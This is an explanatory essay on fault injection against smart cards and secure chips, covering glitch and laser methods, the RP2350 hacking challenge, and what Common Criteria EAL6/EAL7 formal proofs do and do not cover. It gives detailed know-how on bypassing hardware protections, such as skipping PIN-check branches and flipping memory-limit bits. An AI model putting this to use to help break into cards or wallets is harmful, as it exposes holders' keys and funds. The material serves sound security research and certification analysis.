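# Fault injection attacks on formally certified smart cards and secure elements

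## How faults are injected and how secure chips are certified

Fault injection is the deliberate disturbance of a chip while it runs, so that it computes something wrong. A very short drop in the supply voltage, an electromagnetic pulse or a flash of laser light can do this. The technique matters most for smart cards and similar chips, which have to keep secrets even when an attacker has physical possession of them. These chips are also among the few mass-produced goods whose makers prove part of the security mathematically, which they do to get a certificate at the top levels of the Common Criteria, an international standard. Such a proof covers a design or a program and normally relies on the hardware behaving as designed, an assumption that fault injection breaks.

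A PIN check is about the simplest place to see the trouble. Reduced to the steps that a processor carries out, it might look like this:

```
1  compare the entered PIN with the stored PIN
2  if they differ, jump to step 5
3  unlock the card
4  stop
5  subtract one from the remaining tries
6  stop
```

After a wrong PIN, the processor reaches step 2 and jumps to step 5. If a disturbance during step 2 makes the processor behave as if that instruction were absent, it goes on to step 3, which unlocks the card. This is called an instruction skip. The program contains no bug, so a careful reviewer would pass it. A proof that step 3 runs only after a matching PIN would also be valid for a processor that executes every step.

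The program has weak points besides step 2. *Fault Attacks on Secure Embedded Software* (Yuce, Schaumont and Witteman, 2018) traces the effects of a single flipped bit in an imaginary processor. A fault during a comparison can leave a wrong result in the flags (the bits that record the comparison's result), and a fault in the jump can make the processor take the wrong branch. The attacker must time the fault correctly. In this version of the program, a miss uses up one of the remaining tries because the processor then continues to step 5 as usual.

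### Secure elements

A secure element is a chip built to keep secrets and run sensitive code even when an attacker has physical possession of it. Bank cards, SIM cards and electronic passports contain one, as do many phones and the hardware wallets that store cryptocurrency keys. The chip is a small but complete computer. Common Criteria's *Smartcard Evaluation* (2010), a guide for companies seeking certification for such products, shows a typical chip with a processor, several kinds of memory, an external interface, a random number generator, a cryptographic processor and a block marked "security circuitry".

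The secret on a secure chip is usually a cryptographic key. A bank card shows that it is genuine by computing something with its key, which never leaves the chip. An attacker who can inject a fault may therefore try to make the chip output the key, use the key without permission, or run a program that the chip's maker never signed.

### What a disturbance does to a circuit

A clock signal sets the pace of a digital chip. At each tick, a row of flip-flops, which store one bit each, captures a set of values. These pass through logic gates, and another row of flip-flops captures the result at the next tick. The designer has to choose a clock slow enough for signals on the slowest path to settle and stay stable for a short time before the tick, called the setup time. If the tick comes too early or the signal too late, the flip-flop captures an old or half-finished value. It can also hang briefly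 between 0 and 1. *SoK*, a survey of the field for beginners (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), compares this state to a ball on top of a hill that may roll down either side.

A clock glitch shortens one clock cycle, so the next clock edge arrives early. A voltage glitch delays the signal because gates switch more slowly when the voltage drops. Heat also slows them. Yuce and colleagues cite experiments in which all three caused faults by violating the setup time, and Liu and colleagues cite others in which clock and voltage glitches produced identical faults. Both kinds of glitch spread across the whole chip through its clock and power wiring, so the attacker can choose when to inject a fault but has little control over where it occurs. The signal path with the least timing margin tends to fail first.

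To inject a fault with an electromagnetic pulse, the attacker holds a small coil just above the chip and sends a burst of current through the coil. The changing magnetic field induces currents in the part of the circuit under the coil. The reason this causes faults is less settled. One explanation is again that signals arrive late. Another is that the pulse upsets flip-flops while they are capturing a value. Liu and colleagues report experiments in which both seem to happen in the same attack.

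Laser light causes faults by creating a brief, unwanted current inside the chip. A photon with enough energy knocks an electron loose in the silicon and leaves a positively charged gap called a hole. The electric field across certain transistor junctions then pulls the electron and the hole in opposite directions, which produces the current. *Shoot on (Core)Sight* (Plin, 2026) explains this process and why attackers often work from the back of the chip. Metal wiring covers the front, while silicon lets some near-infrared light through from behind. A pulse that is too strong disturbs several parts of the circuit at once or triggers a short circuit known as latch-up, after which the chip stops responding and may be permanently damaged.

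The methods compare roughly as follows. The ratings for precision draw on Yuce and colleagues, the prices on Liu and colleagues.

| Method | Area affected | Timing | Access needed | Equipment (US dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock glitch | Whole chip | Nanoseconds | An external clock pin | 50 to 600 |
| Voltage glitch | Whole chip | Fine, but harder to control than a clock glitch | The supply pin | 50 to 600 |
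| Electromagnetic pulse | Millimetres | Nanoseconds | A coil close to the package, which can stay shut | 4,000 to over 10,000 |
| Laser | Micrometres | Nanoseconds | An opened package and bare silicon | 500 to over 50,000 |

The first method in the table does not work on a chip that generates its own clock. With the other methods, the attacker has to choose between low price and precision, though the prices are less firm than the table suggests. Yuce and colleagues mention an attack with electromagnetic pulses from an ordinary gas lighter, and Tom's Hardware's *Hackers hope to democratize laser-based processor hacking* describes an open design for a laser station at around $500. The same article puts commercial stations at up to $150,000, and Plin worked with a setup worth about $250,000. The attacker also has to find the right place and moment to inject the fault, which can take months.

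On phones and larger computers, malicious software can cause faults without any equipment or physical contact with the device. It can push another processor core outside its safe voltage and frequency, or repeatedly read the same rows of memory until neighbouring cells lose their charge, an attack called Rowhammer. Smart cards don't have the power-management drivers and large memory chips that these attacks rely on.

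### Fault models

To defend against these physical effects, a programmer needs a fault model, a precise description of which errors an attacker can cause, how many, and where. Common models include the bit flip, in which one stored bit changes to its opposite, and data corruption, in which a whole byte or word takes a wrong, perhaps random, value. Lasers and electromagnetic pulses can also force a bit to a chosen value. An instruction skip, another common model, makes the processor behave as if one instruction were missing, and a wrong branch sends the program down the path it should not have taken.

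These descriptions of effects overlap. Yuce and colleagues show how much a fault's effect depends on where it lands. If one bit of an input flips while the processor combines two numbers bit by bit, one bit of the result is wrong. If one bit flips while the processor computes a memory address, it loads the content of a different address, and any number of bits may be wrong. If the flip lands in an instruction's code, the processor executes a different instruction. If that instruction does nothing important, the program behaves as though the processor had skipped the original.

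Most faults are transient, but a wrong bit in a register (a small store inside the chip) stays wrong until something overwrites it. Some registers, such as those that hold security settings, may keep the wrong value until the chip restarts.

Any claim that a program withstands faults assumes a model of which faults can occur. If the PIN check compares the entered and stored PINs twice, with a separate jump each time, one skip no longer opens the card, but two skips still do. A proof for single skips doesn't cover double skips, so much depends on whether anyone can produce two precise faults in a row, which is an engineering question rather than a mathematical one.

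### From theory to a camera flash

The theory of fault attacks on cryptography dates from 1997, when *On the importance of checking cryptographic protocols for faults*, by Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton, showed mathematically that a single faulty signature from a common implementation of RSA, a widely used signature scheme, exposes the secret key. In the 2001 journal version, *On the Importance of Eliminating Errors in Cryptographic Computations*, Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton still described their attacks as theoretical and knew of no published experiment with them. They also thought that sensors in most smart cards probably made a useful fault more expensive than it was worth.

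By 2002, people knew how to glitch a chip's power or clock, and many manufacturers had built in defences against this. That year, in *Optical Fault Induction Attacks*, Skorobogatov and Anderson got round those defences with light. They taped a $30 second-hand camera flash to a probing station's microscope and narrowed the beam with a hole in aluminium foil. By aiming it at the exposed memory of an ordinary microcontroller, they could change any single bit in that memory.

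Each cell of this kind of memory is a pair of small circuits that hold each other in a stable state. Light makes one transistor conduct briefly, which flips the cell. Light on one spot turned a 1 into a 0, and light on another turned a 0 into a 1. The $30 cost excludes the microscope, but the experiment still showed that such precision did not require an expensive laser. Skorobogatov and Anderson called the method "semi-invasive" because the attacker opens the package but makes no electrical contact with the chip and does not mechanically damage its surface. They wrote that, as they understood it, the technique could carry out the 1997 attack on at least one smart card then on the market.

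### Countermeasures

Chip designers defend against fault injection partly with sensors, which can monitor a chip's voltage, clock, temperature or exposure to light and reset the chip when a reading looks wrong. The RP2350, a microcontroller that Raspberry Pi launched in August 2024, has four glitch detectors spread over the silicon. According to IOActive's *Characterizing the Raspberry Pico 2 FI Countermeasures* (2025), each detector contains two storage cells that should always match. A glitch that flips one of them triggers the detector immediately. To catch a glitch that flips both, the designers delayed the feedback in one cell so that the two differ a clock cycle later. A sensor like this detects only what it measures at its own location, and it may miss a pulse that strikes elsewhere.

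Shields are layers of metal over the circuit that keep out probes and light from the front. Skorobogatov and Anderson warned that an infrared laser aimed through the back of the chip bypasses them. They proposed changing the logic so that two wires carry each bit, with high-low for one value and low-high for the other. High-high signals an alarm, which tends to spread through the circuit and lock it.

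Error-detecting and error-correcting codes do something similar for stored data. The chip keeps extra bits computed from the data, and if a bit flips, the two no longer match. A cruder method is to keep several copies. The RP2350 stores its most critical settings eight times and treats a setting as switched on if at least three copies are set.

Another defence is duplicated computation, in which the chip does the work twice and compares the results, or checks a result before outputting it. Boneh and colleagues recommended such a check as the simplest defence. But the comparison is itself an instruction, much like step 2 of the PIN check, and an attacker may be able to skip it. Designers therefore move some of the checking into separate hardware. Raspberry Pi's *Understanding RP2350's security features* (2025) describes one example, the RP2350's "redundancy coprocessor". The program signals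 the start of each stage to the coprocessor, which halts the whole chip if a stage is missing or out of order. Programmers have to insert these instructions themselves, as Raspberry Pi did extensively in the boot code that it ships inside the chip.

Random delays are meant to make it harder for an attacker to time a fault. The redundancy coprocessor can add a random delay to each of its instructions, but Raspberry Pi now advises against using this feature because it can make attacks easier in practice.

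### The RP2350 challenge

Raspberry Pi tested these defences publicly by offering $10,000 to the first person who could read a secret number out of a locked RP2350. When nobody had managed it within a month, the company doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of 2024. In January 2025 it announced four winners in *Security through transparency* and paid each of them the full prize. A fifth attack came from Hextree, a team the company had hired to examine the chip. Together, the five attacks used nearly every method in the table above, plus one that is not fault injection.

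Aedan Cullen attacked the power supply of the one-time programmable memory that holds the chip's security settings. Once programmed, this memory cannot be changed back. When the chip starts, it reads the settings and, close to each important read, a known "guard" value. This was meant to detect power faults, which were expected to corrupt the guard value. But when the power drops, the memory can keep returning the last value it read. Cullen cut the power just after a guard read, so the chip received the guard value instead of its real settings. When interpreted as settings, that value happens to start the other type of processor core with debugging allowed.

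Marius Muench used a voltage glitch to skip one instruction in the code that restarts the chip, which made the chip start an unsigned program. The code that receives the restart command was protected against faults, but the function it calls was not, because its programmers assumed the command had already been checked. The chip's glitch detectors suit a 150 MHz clock, but this part of the boot code runs on a slower one, according to slides for *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025), a paper the attackers later wrote together. Muench called the work a multi-month project with many dead ends.

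Kévin Courdesses ground away part of the package and aimed a home-built laser at the back of the chip. A single fault made the chip check a properly signed program but then run an unsigned one. Laser light does not disturb the supply voltage, so the detectors did not trigger. Hextree also avoided triggering them, by using electromagnetic pulses that affect only a small area. Their attack took two faults, each on a particular instruction, and left a page of secret memory unlocked. Raspberry Pi says that the double fault works "with reasonable reliability", which probably matters to anyone who relies on a single-fault model.

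The remaining winner, the security company IOActive, read the memory cells under a focused ion beam. This technique images the cells without causing computation errors, so a chip needs more than resistance to faults to resist tampering.

Raspberry Pi concluded that it had overestimated its glitch detection, the difficulty of injecting multiple faults, and what a laser attack costs. In IOActive's measurements, up to about 14% of voltage glitches disturbed a test program when the detectors were off. The detectors caught nothing at their two lowest sensitivity levels, but at the highest, only about one glitch in 625,000 disturbed the program without setting off an alarm. The test rig could make 30 attempts a second, which works out to one success in less than six hours. IOActive had full control of the chip in these tests and ran a program that constantly repeated the vulnerable instruction.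 It estimates that a real attack of this kind, against software with its own countermeasures, might take several months.

Raspberry Pi then revised the chip. According to Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge*, the A4 version, from July 2025, fixes all four weaknesses that involved faults, but not the one that IOActive found with the ion beam. By late July 2026 Plin had broken the A4 as well, using a laser, with the glitch detectors at their most sensitive. The setting that forbids debugging is protected by being stored in eight copies, but while the chip runs, a single ordinary register can override it, and nothing protects this register against faults. Plin located the register by the faint light that transistors emit when they switch, then found two sites, less than two thousandths of a millimetre apart, where a laser pulse switched debugging back on. Once Plin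 had calibrated the equipment, regaining access took as little as five seconds. Plin extracted the secret by combining this attack with a restart mode in which the owner's program never gets to lock the memory.

The demonstration used one chip, destructive preparation and a laboratory few attackers own. Its lesson about design is easier to learn, because Muench found the same gap in the boot code, where an undefended step followed a well-defended one.

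None of this applies directly to bank cards, because the RP2350 is a general-purpose microcontroller that costs about a dollar, and Raspberry Pi does not sell it as a secure element with a high Common Criteria certificate. IOActive nonetheless thinks it may be among the most secure general-purpose microcontrollers on the market.

### The Common Criteria

Buyers of bank cards and passports mostly rely on certificates, rather than public prizes, to judge how well a chip resists attack. The Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408) are the international standard under which laboratories evaluate security products and governments certify them.

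An evaluation starts with a sponsor, who requests it and usually pays for it. According to Common Criteria's smart card guide, the sponsor may be the developer, the company that issues the cards, or an independent customer. The sponsor has to decide whether the evaluation will cover the bare chip, the software, or both. Evaluating software together with a chip that already has its own certificate is called a composite evaluation.

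The security target is a document that defines what the laboratory will evaluate, against which threats and under which assumptions. All parties must approve it. It is the first thing to read behind any certificate, because nobody had to examine the threats it leaves out. When writing a security target, a sponsor can adopt a protection profile, which is a ready-made set of requirements for a type of product, such as smart card chips. This makes certificates from different manufacturers easier to compare.

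A licensed laboratory then evaluates the chip. A certification body, usually a government agency, licenses and oversees the laboratories and issues the certificate. Since the sponsor is often the manufacturer, that oversight is the main safeguard against a laboratory that is lenient with a paying client.

The best-known part of a certificate is its evaluation assurance level (EAL), from 1 to 7. ISO (2026) describes the levels as packages of requirements that differ in the rigour and depth of the evaluation. The levels differ in the evidence that the developer must provide. Their official names in the Common Criteria don't help an outsider much. EAL4 is "methodically designed, tested and reviewed", and the names of EAL5 and EAL6 are almost identical.

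At EAL4, the laboratory examines the design and at least part of the implementation (source code or circuit descriptions) for weaknesses. EAL5 requires a well-structured product and a semi-formal description of its design, written in a notation with fixed rules instead of free prose. Mathematics first becomes compulsory at EAL6, which requires a formal security policy model (ADV_SPM.1), a mathematical model of chosen security functions with proofs of their properties. At EAL7, the developer must also specify the product's interfaces and high-level design formally and prove that the two correspond.

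Vulnerability analysis, in which the laboratory attacks the product, is a separate activity with its own levels. At the most demanding level, AVA_VAN.5, the laboratory attacks the product as a highly capable attacker would and scores each attack by the time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment it needs. For a smart card chip, these attacks include glitches and lasers. EAL6 and EAL7 include AVA_VAN.5, and sponsors of smart card evaluations routinely add it to lower levels. The "+" in "EAL4+" or "EAL5+" stands for additions of this kind.

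A chip certified at EAL4+ and another at EAL6+ may well have faced attack testing at the same level. The EAL6+ chip has more design evidence and a formal model, but it does not necessarily withstand a laser any better, because the EAL measures how rigorously evaluators examined the product rather than how well it resists physical attack. ADV_SPM.1 does not require the formal model to include faults, so a proof can be complete and correct while assuming that every instruction always executes. To find out whether a laboratory tried to make a particular chip skip an instruction, a reader has to check the AVA_VAN level on the certificate and the threats in the security target.

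## What is proved about a chip certified at EAL6 or EAL7

The formal proofs behind an EAL6 or EAL7 certificate for a smart card chip are mostly about isolation. They show that one program on the chip cannot read or change another's memory, as long as the hardware works as designed. They usually cover a few chosen functions and leave out the rest of the chip, including most of its defences against faults.

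### A memory unit certified at EAL7

In March 2013, one component of a Samsung smart card chip, the memory management unit, received a certificate at EAL7, the highest level. This circuit decides whether the processor may access a given place in memory. Samsung developed it with Trusted Labs, and the French laboratory CEA-Leti evaluated it.

The certification report by ANSSI (2013), France's cybersecurity agency, describes nine "channels" through which the processor reaches memory. Three lead to program code in flash memory, which keeps its contents without power, and one leads to code in RAM, the chip's working memory. Two lead to data in flash and three to data in RAM. Each channel has a base address, a limit address and access rights, which can allow executing, reading, or both reading and writing. If a program requests any other access, the unit sends the processor an interrupt, a signal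 that makes it stop its current task and run a routine that handles the violation. A card that holds a payment application and a transport pass from different companies can use this mechanism to keep them apart.

The rule is short enough to write down in full:

```
grant      if some channel has  base ≤ address ≤ limit
           and its rights include the requested operation
interrupt  otherwise
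```

A simplified model built from this description (it is not Samsung's own) shows what the proof looks like. The property to prove is an invariant, which means that it holds in every state the system can reach. Here it is that every access the unit has granted lay within a channel that permitted it at the time. A proof by induction shows that the property holds at the start and that no permitted step can break it:

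1. After a reset, the unit has not granted any access yet, so nothing can violate the property.
2. When the processor requests an access, the unit grants it only if the check succeeds. A new grant therefore satisfies the property, and a refusal adds no grant.
3. When the operating system changes a channel, the unit grants nothing. Earlier grants still count as correct because the property refers to the channels as they were at the time.

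The model contains no other steps, so the property holds after any sequence of these steps. Testing could not replace this proof, because with 16-bit addresses, the base, limit and requested address of a single channel already have about 280 trillion combinations.

### The same unit with one bit wrong

Suppose that a channel lets a program read addresses 0x1000 to 0x1FFF (the "0x" marks hexadecimal numbers). The unit keeps the limit in a register of 16 bits. A laser pulse now flips bit 13, counting from zero at the right:

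```
before   0001 1111 1111 1111   =  0x1FFF
after    0011 1111 1111 1111   =  0x3FFF
```

The program then tries to access address 0x3000, where another application might store a key. The address is between the base and the new limit, so the unit allows the access and sends no interrupt.

The proof is still valid, and the unit applied its rule correctly, since 0x3000 lies within the channel as the register now defines it. But in the model, a limit changes only when the operating system changes it, and here it changed without the operating system doing anything. The model does not contain that step, so the proof no longer applies to the chip from then on.

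The attacker could also target the unit's answer. ANSSI's diagram shows the answer as just "OK" or "not OK", so changing it at the right moment would let an access through regardless of what the channels contain. A fault in one register could plausibly undo a protection, since Plin's attack on the RP2350 switched debugging back on this way.

The designers could model the fault as a fourth kind of step, in which any stored bit may flip. The induction then fails at that step. If the unit keeps two copies of every base, limit and set of access rights and compares them before every use, the proof holds again for a single flip, because the copies no longer match and the unit can send an interrupt. The proof still fails if an attacker can flip the same bit in both copies.

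Some models are too abstract to express a flipped address bit. *Security Policy*, a small public example written for the B method (a formal method for specifying systems and proving their properties), describes memory access on a smart card intended for EAL5+. One of its invariants is that only a program in supervisor mode can read the secure part of the read-only memory. The model has memory cells but no addresses, so it cannot represent this fault. Leaving out such detail makes a proof manageable, but the people writing a model have to decide which details matter to security.

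### From the 1999 chip model to memory management

This way of modelling chips goes back at least to 1999, when Lotz, Kessler and Walter, in *A Formal Security Model for Microprocessor Hardware*, described a model of a complete security processor. Siemens needed it for a certificate under ITSEC, a European predecessor of the Common Criteria that required a formal model from its level E4 upwards. Nobody knew yet which operating system or applications would run on the chip, so the model treats them as unspecified functions and data that the hardware has to protect.

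A state of the model consists of the chip's life-cycle phase, its available functions and its data. In the first phase, the manufacturer can run test functions. When the chip passes a test, it moves to a later phase and loses the test functions it no longer needs. A test function left active in a finished card could give an attacker a way around its protections. Every security objective has the form "this bad thing never happens", so Lotz and colleagues could prove them by induction, as in the memory example.

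This early model accepts three kinds of input: a request to execute a function, a request to load a new value, and "spy", which represents an attempt to force information out of the chip without executing any function, typically by a physical attack. The model therefore includes physical attackers only as eavesdroppers, and none of the three inputs makes the processor execute a function wrongly.

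Lotz and colleagues also assume that only "reasonable" inputs occur. They define "reasonable" in a list of assumptions, and rely on the chip's security mechanisms to make those assumptions true. This is a sound way to organise an argument if someone checks the mechanisms by other means.

Four years later, *A Formal Security Model of the Infineon SLE 88 Smart Card Memory Management* (von Oheimb, Walter and Lotz, 2003) added a model of memory protection. The SLE 88 divides its memory into 256 "packages", three of which hold privileged software such as the operating system. Each 256-byte section has one set of access rights for the package that owns it and another for all other packages. The proofs use Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step mechanically.

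The work found that a package can lose its memory protection even when the chip enforces all access rights correctly. Programs on this chip use virtual addresses, which the hardware translates into physical ones, and two virtual addresses can lead to the same physical memory. One package can therefore forbid all others to write to a piece of memory while another has permission to write to it through a different address. The chip's own driver avoids such double mappings, but privileged software can create them. Von Oheimb and colleagues worked out that they are harmless only when both packages give everyone read and write access to the shared memory, or both give everyone read-only access.

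A prose specification could easily hide a problem like this, and finding it is a good argument for formal models even when no certificate is required. However, the SLE 88 model's inputs are ordinary operations such as reads, writes, jumps and changes to the access tables, and they do not include physical disturbance.

### What evaluators accept as a proof

CEA-Leti evaluated the Samsung unit under rules that DCSSI, ANSSI's predecessor, had published in *Target of evaluation's security policies formal modelling* (2008), also known as Note 12. The rules require the developer to write two formal descriptions, one of how the security functions behave and one of the properties the product should have, which are taken from the objectives in its security target. The developer then proves that the behaviour can never lead to an insecure state, and the laboratory checks the proof with the developer's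 own tools.

The proof connects these two descriptions. An informal argument, which the laboratory judges, has to show that they match the prose of the security target. The developer must also show that the model agrees with the specification of the product's interfaces. At EAL6 a semi-formal argument is enough, while at EAL7 part of the specification is formal and the developer has to prove the match for that part. Even at EAL7 only the high-level design is formal. The detailed design beneath it is semi-formal, and nobody has to prove that the finished circuit implements the model.

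DCSSI uses "hypotheses" to mean statements that a proof relies on but does not establish. The developer has to justify them and identify any hidden ones that result from how the model was built. A hypothesis may repeat something that the security target leaves to the product's environment. For a program, an obvious hypothesis is that the hardware works correctly.

The choice of what to model is partly negotiable. Version 3.1 of the Common Criteria, which applied in 2013, let the developer name the policies to be modelled and gave the laboratory no criterion for objecting. France added a check: the laboratory draws up an ideal list of properties and compares it with what the developer modelled. If the laboratory and the developer disagree, the certification body decides, and it may accept less than the ideal for economic reasons as long as the developer commits to doing better in future evaluations.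 This probably helped companies get started, but it also means two certificates at the same level can rest on proofs of quite different scope.

### MULTOS M3 and its assumptions

The second EAL7 certificate of 2013 was for software. MULTOS is an operating system that lets several applications share a smart card. In July, ANSSI (2013) certified the virtual machine of MULTOS M3, which has one subsystem that interprets the applications' instructions and another that manages their memory. The whole operating system has fourteen subsystems, according to *MULTOS M3 Common Criteria Virtual Machine Public Security Target* (Riseborough, 2013). The wider product, which includes the rest of the operating system, was evaluated separately at EAL5+.

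The MULTOS virtual machine interprets each application instruction instead of letting the processor run it directly, so it can check every memory access as it happens. An application can use its own code and data, some shared routines and a public data area. It cannot write to any program code, even its own. If it tries to access memory outside its area, the virtual machine ends the session and the card stops responding.

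To limit the evaluation to two subsystems, Riseborough turned twelve of the wider product's objectives into assumptions. One reads, "The continued correct operation of the security functions is assumed." Two others assume that something prevents tampering with the security-critical parts and that something protects sensitive data in memory from corruption. Riseborough leaves all three to the rest of MULTOS. Together, these assumptions exclude the effects that fault injection is meant to produce.

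The list of threats in the same document still includes an attacker who changes security data by "electronic perturbation", and classes this as a threat that needs protection within the evaluated product. Someone who read only the threats might conclude that the two subsystems themselves resist faults, so a reader has to check the assumptions as well to find out what an EAL7 evaluation covers.

The two subsystems do handle one physical event, a loss of power in the middle of a command, which happens whenever somebody pulls a card out of a reader too early. They undo half-finished changes to memory at the next start. A power cut is much easier to handle than a glitch because it stops the program, while a glitch lets the program continue with a wrong value.

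### Certificates for parts of a chip

The 2022 edition of the Common Criteria tightened ADV_SPM.1, the rule on formal models. The rule now requires a model of all the security functions it applies to, which for an ordinary certificate means every security function of the product. Developers and laboratories had already found this hard for complex products because of the work involved, so European certification bodies agreed on a transitional rule, set out in the Joint Interpretation Library's *ADV_SPM.1 interpretation for [CC:2022] transition* (2024).

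For smart card chips, the rule requires the formal model to cover at least memory management and code loading (installing software on the chip), where the chip has these functions. For Java Card platforms, which run small Java applications and are covered in the next section, the model must include at least the firewall between applications. According to the Joint Interpretation Library, these chips and platforms account for almost all certificates at EAL6 and EAL7 in the past 20 years. Developers may model more than the required minimum, which does not include fault detection.

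In return, the certificate must state one level for the whole product and another for the parts with a formal model. The whole product must still reach at least EAL4 with AVA_VAN.5, so the laboratory attacks all of it. The arrangement ends once a revised protection profile is certified, or earlier if the European recognition agreement lapses.

The effect is visible on the certificate for Samsung's S3D350A family of chips. The first version was dated 12 February 2025, and sec-certs, a public database of certificates, lists it simply as EAL6+. On 9 May, ANSSI (2025) cancelled it and issued a corrected one for the same version of the chip. The whole chip is now at EAL5+, and only four named parts are at EAL6+:

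- memory access control
- access control for the bootloader, the program that loads other software
- the security detectors' reaction to incidents
- the "non-reversibility" of test mode, meaning that a chip which has left test mode cannot go back

The last of these is close to what Lotz and colleagues modelled in 1999. ANSSI divided the certificate for another Samsung family, the S3FT9MF, in the same way.

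The drop from EAL6+ to EAL5+ on this certificate concerns only the formal model, which ADV_SPM.1 requires. The "+" on the whole chip stands for a long list of additions, including AVA_VAN.5. Measured against the table of requirements in ANSSI's 2013 reports, these additions bring the chip up to EAL6 in every other respect. The corrected version does not make the chip any weaker, but it shows a buyer which parts the proofs cover.

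### The case for proving only a part

Cost is the reason certification bodies give most openly for partial models. Someone has to write the model, prove its properties and update it for each new version of the chip, and the laboratory has to understand and check all of it. If companies had to choose between a complete model and none, many would probably choose none.

Memory isolation is a good property to prove first because a malicious application could exploit a logical flaw in it with software alone, on every card of that type. Fault injection, by contrast, usually requires the attacker to have the particular card in hand. An isolation flaw in the hardware may also be impossible to repair once the cards are issued. A proof of isolation is therefore very valuable to a bank that lets other companies put applications on its cards, even if the proof does not cover faults at all.

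Isolation is also among the easier things to prove, because it concerns addresses and access rights, which are either right or wrong. A light sensor or voltage detector responds to continuous quantities, and its behaviour depends on its position, manufacturing tolerances and reaction time. There is no comparably simple rule for which laser pulses it will catch. What developers prove therefore depends partly on what suits the method, and the unmodelled parts are not necessarily less important to an attacker. Note 12 requires the laboratory to look for contradictions between the model and the security functions outside it. This check catches inconsistent rules, but it cannot show that an unmodelled circuit withstands a disturbance.

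### Proving the reaction to an alarm

Of the four parts on the S3D350A certificate, the detectors' reaction comes closest to fault injection. The certificate gives only its name, but the natural property to prove is that whenever a detector raises an alarm, the chip goes into a safe state, for example by resetting. Protection against faults needs a second claim as well:

```
reaction    an alarm occurs                 →  the chip enters a safe state
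detection   a harmful disturbance occurs    →  an alarm occurs
```

Proving that a chip reacts correctly to an alarm does not prove that its detectors will notice a fault. A chip whose detectors never raised an alarm would still satisfy the first property, because it would have nothing to react to. In the attacks on the RP2350, Courdesses's laser and Hextree's electromagnetic pulses caused useful faults without triggering the glitch detectors, so the chip's reaction to an alarm did not matter.

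Proving that a chip responds to every alarm is still useful, because a designer could easily overlook a combination of detector and operating mode in which the chip fails to respond, perhaps during start-up. A proof over all the modelled states rules out such mistakes. But it assumes that the circuits or programs that produce the response work correctly, and an attacker who can inject one fault to cause damage may be able to inject another to suppress the response.

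The second line is a claim about the chip's physical behavior, so supporting it means disturbing real chips and seeing what happens. A later section describes a laser attack on a payment card with a chip of the S3D350A family.

### Where fault resistance is handled

Fault injection appears in the security targets of smart card chips under the name "malfunction". The S3D350A, like most of its competitors, follows the standard protection profile for such chips. The profile describes an attacker who applies "environmental stress" to change or disable security functions, for instance by running the chip outside its normal operating conditions. Riseborough quotes very similar wording for the Infineon chip underneath MULTOS.

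Two complementary requirements address this threat. FRU_FLT.2, "limited fault tolerance", requires the chip to keep working correctly under any conditions that its detectors do not flag. FPT_FLS.1, "failure with preservation of secure state", requires it to remain in a secure state under conditions it cannot tolerate. For example, the chip should compute as usual if the supply voltage drops slightly, but detect a larger drop and stop. An attacker looks for a gap between the two requirements, a disturbance strong enough to cause an error but too brief or too local to trigger a detector. A third requirement, FPT_PHP.3, covers resistance to physical attack in general.

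According to sec-certs, the security target of the S3D350A contains all three. They describe what the chip must achieve, and the 2024 rule does not require a formal model of any of them.

The same requirement label can cover different things in different documents. In the MULTOS virtual machine's security target, FPT_FLS.1 lists only two failures, both caused by misbehaving software: an application trying to execute code outside its own area, and an application trying to access data outside it. In a chip's security target, the same label refers to glitches and other abnormal conditions.

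Samsung's *ST(Security Target) Lite* (2026), for the related S3FT9MH family, also puts malfunctions and memory access control in separate groups of requirements. Its handling instructions include a warning to customers that bright light makes the bare chips malfunction. Skorobogatov and Anderson exploited this effect with their camera flash.

Programmers share responsibility for the chip's security. The Infineon chip's security target assumes that the software running on it follows the manufacturer's guidance and accounts for the findings of the chip's evaluation. Such guidance typically includes measures like repeating a sensitive check. In a composite evaluation, evaluators check whether the software complies, so a well-tested chip with carelessly written software should not pass.

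The main evidence comes from the laboratory's own attacks under AVA_VAN.5. According to ANSSI, the points scale for smart cards is stricter than the standard one for other products. This testing can reveal the steps that a formal model leaves out. But it covers only the attacks that one team tried in a limited time, whereas a proof covers every sequence of steps in its model.

The EAL7 memory unit was evaluated with no application installed on the chip, and the evaluation covered only one small function, so ANSSI warns that its assessment of the unit's resistance rests on highly generic attacks. The laboratory tested one of the three chips that contain the unit and took it as representative, since they differ only in the size of their flash memory. ANSSI's report and the 2025 certificate for the S3D350A both carry a general warning that a certificate does not guarantee a product free of exploitable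 vulnerabilities.

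## Java Card: proved isolation between applications and laser attacks on it

Java Card is a reduced version of Java for smart cards. It lets applications from different companies share one card and keeps them apart mainly in software. Gemalto, and later Thales, proved that their versions of this software isolate applications correctly. In 2010, two teams showed that a fault can break this kind of isolation when combined with an application that passes the standard check before loading.

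### Applications, bytecode and the firewall

A compiler translates a Java Card application into bytecode, a series of simple instructions for an imaginary processor. A virtual machine on the card interprets these instructions one by one, as in MULTOS.

Applications never handle memory addresses directly. They keep their data in objects, such as a key or a PIN, and access them through references. Inside the card, a reference is only a number, so an application that could use a number it chose as a reference could try to reach any object on the card. Java therefore gives every value a type, which fixes whether it is a plain number, a reference to a key or something else.

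The bytecode verifier is a program that checks for such type errors before an application goes onto the card. It examines the instructions without running them and rejects the application if any instruction could receive a value of the wrong type. Dubreuil (2016), in *Java Card security, Software and Combined attacks*, explains that a full verifier needs too much time and memory for a smart card, so it normally runs on an outside computer. Most cards also require cryptographic authentication to load an application.

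The firewall operates later, while applications run. Each package of code has its own "context", and every object belongs to the context of the application that created it. When an application tries to use an object, the virtual machine compares the object's context with the one now running and refuses access if they differ. The two main exceptions are that the card's system software may use any object and that an application may deliberately share an object through a special interface.

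The firewall depends on the verifier because the firewall's comparison is valid only if the reference points to a real object whose header identifies the true owner. Many virtual machines do not check again for type errors that the verifier has ruled out, which saves time on a slow chip.

### Gemalto's proof in Coq

In September 2007, DCSSI (2007) certified the Java Card system of Gemalto's Usimera Protect, a SIM card. The card's chip belongs to Infineon's SLE 88 family, whose memory management von Oheimb and colleagues had modelled four years earlier. The certificate is EAL4+, but Gemalto met the EAL7 requirements for specification, design and code.

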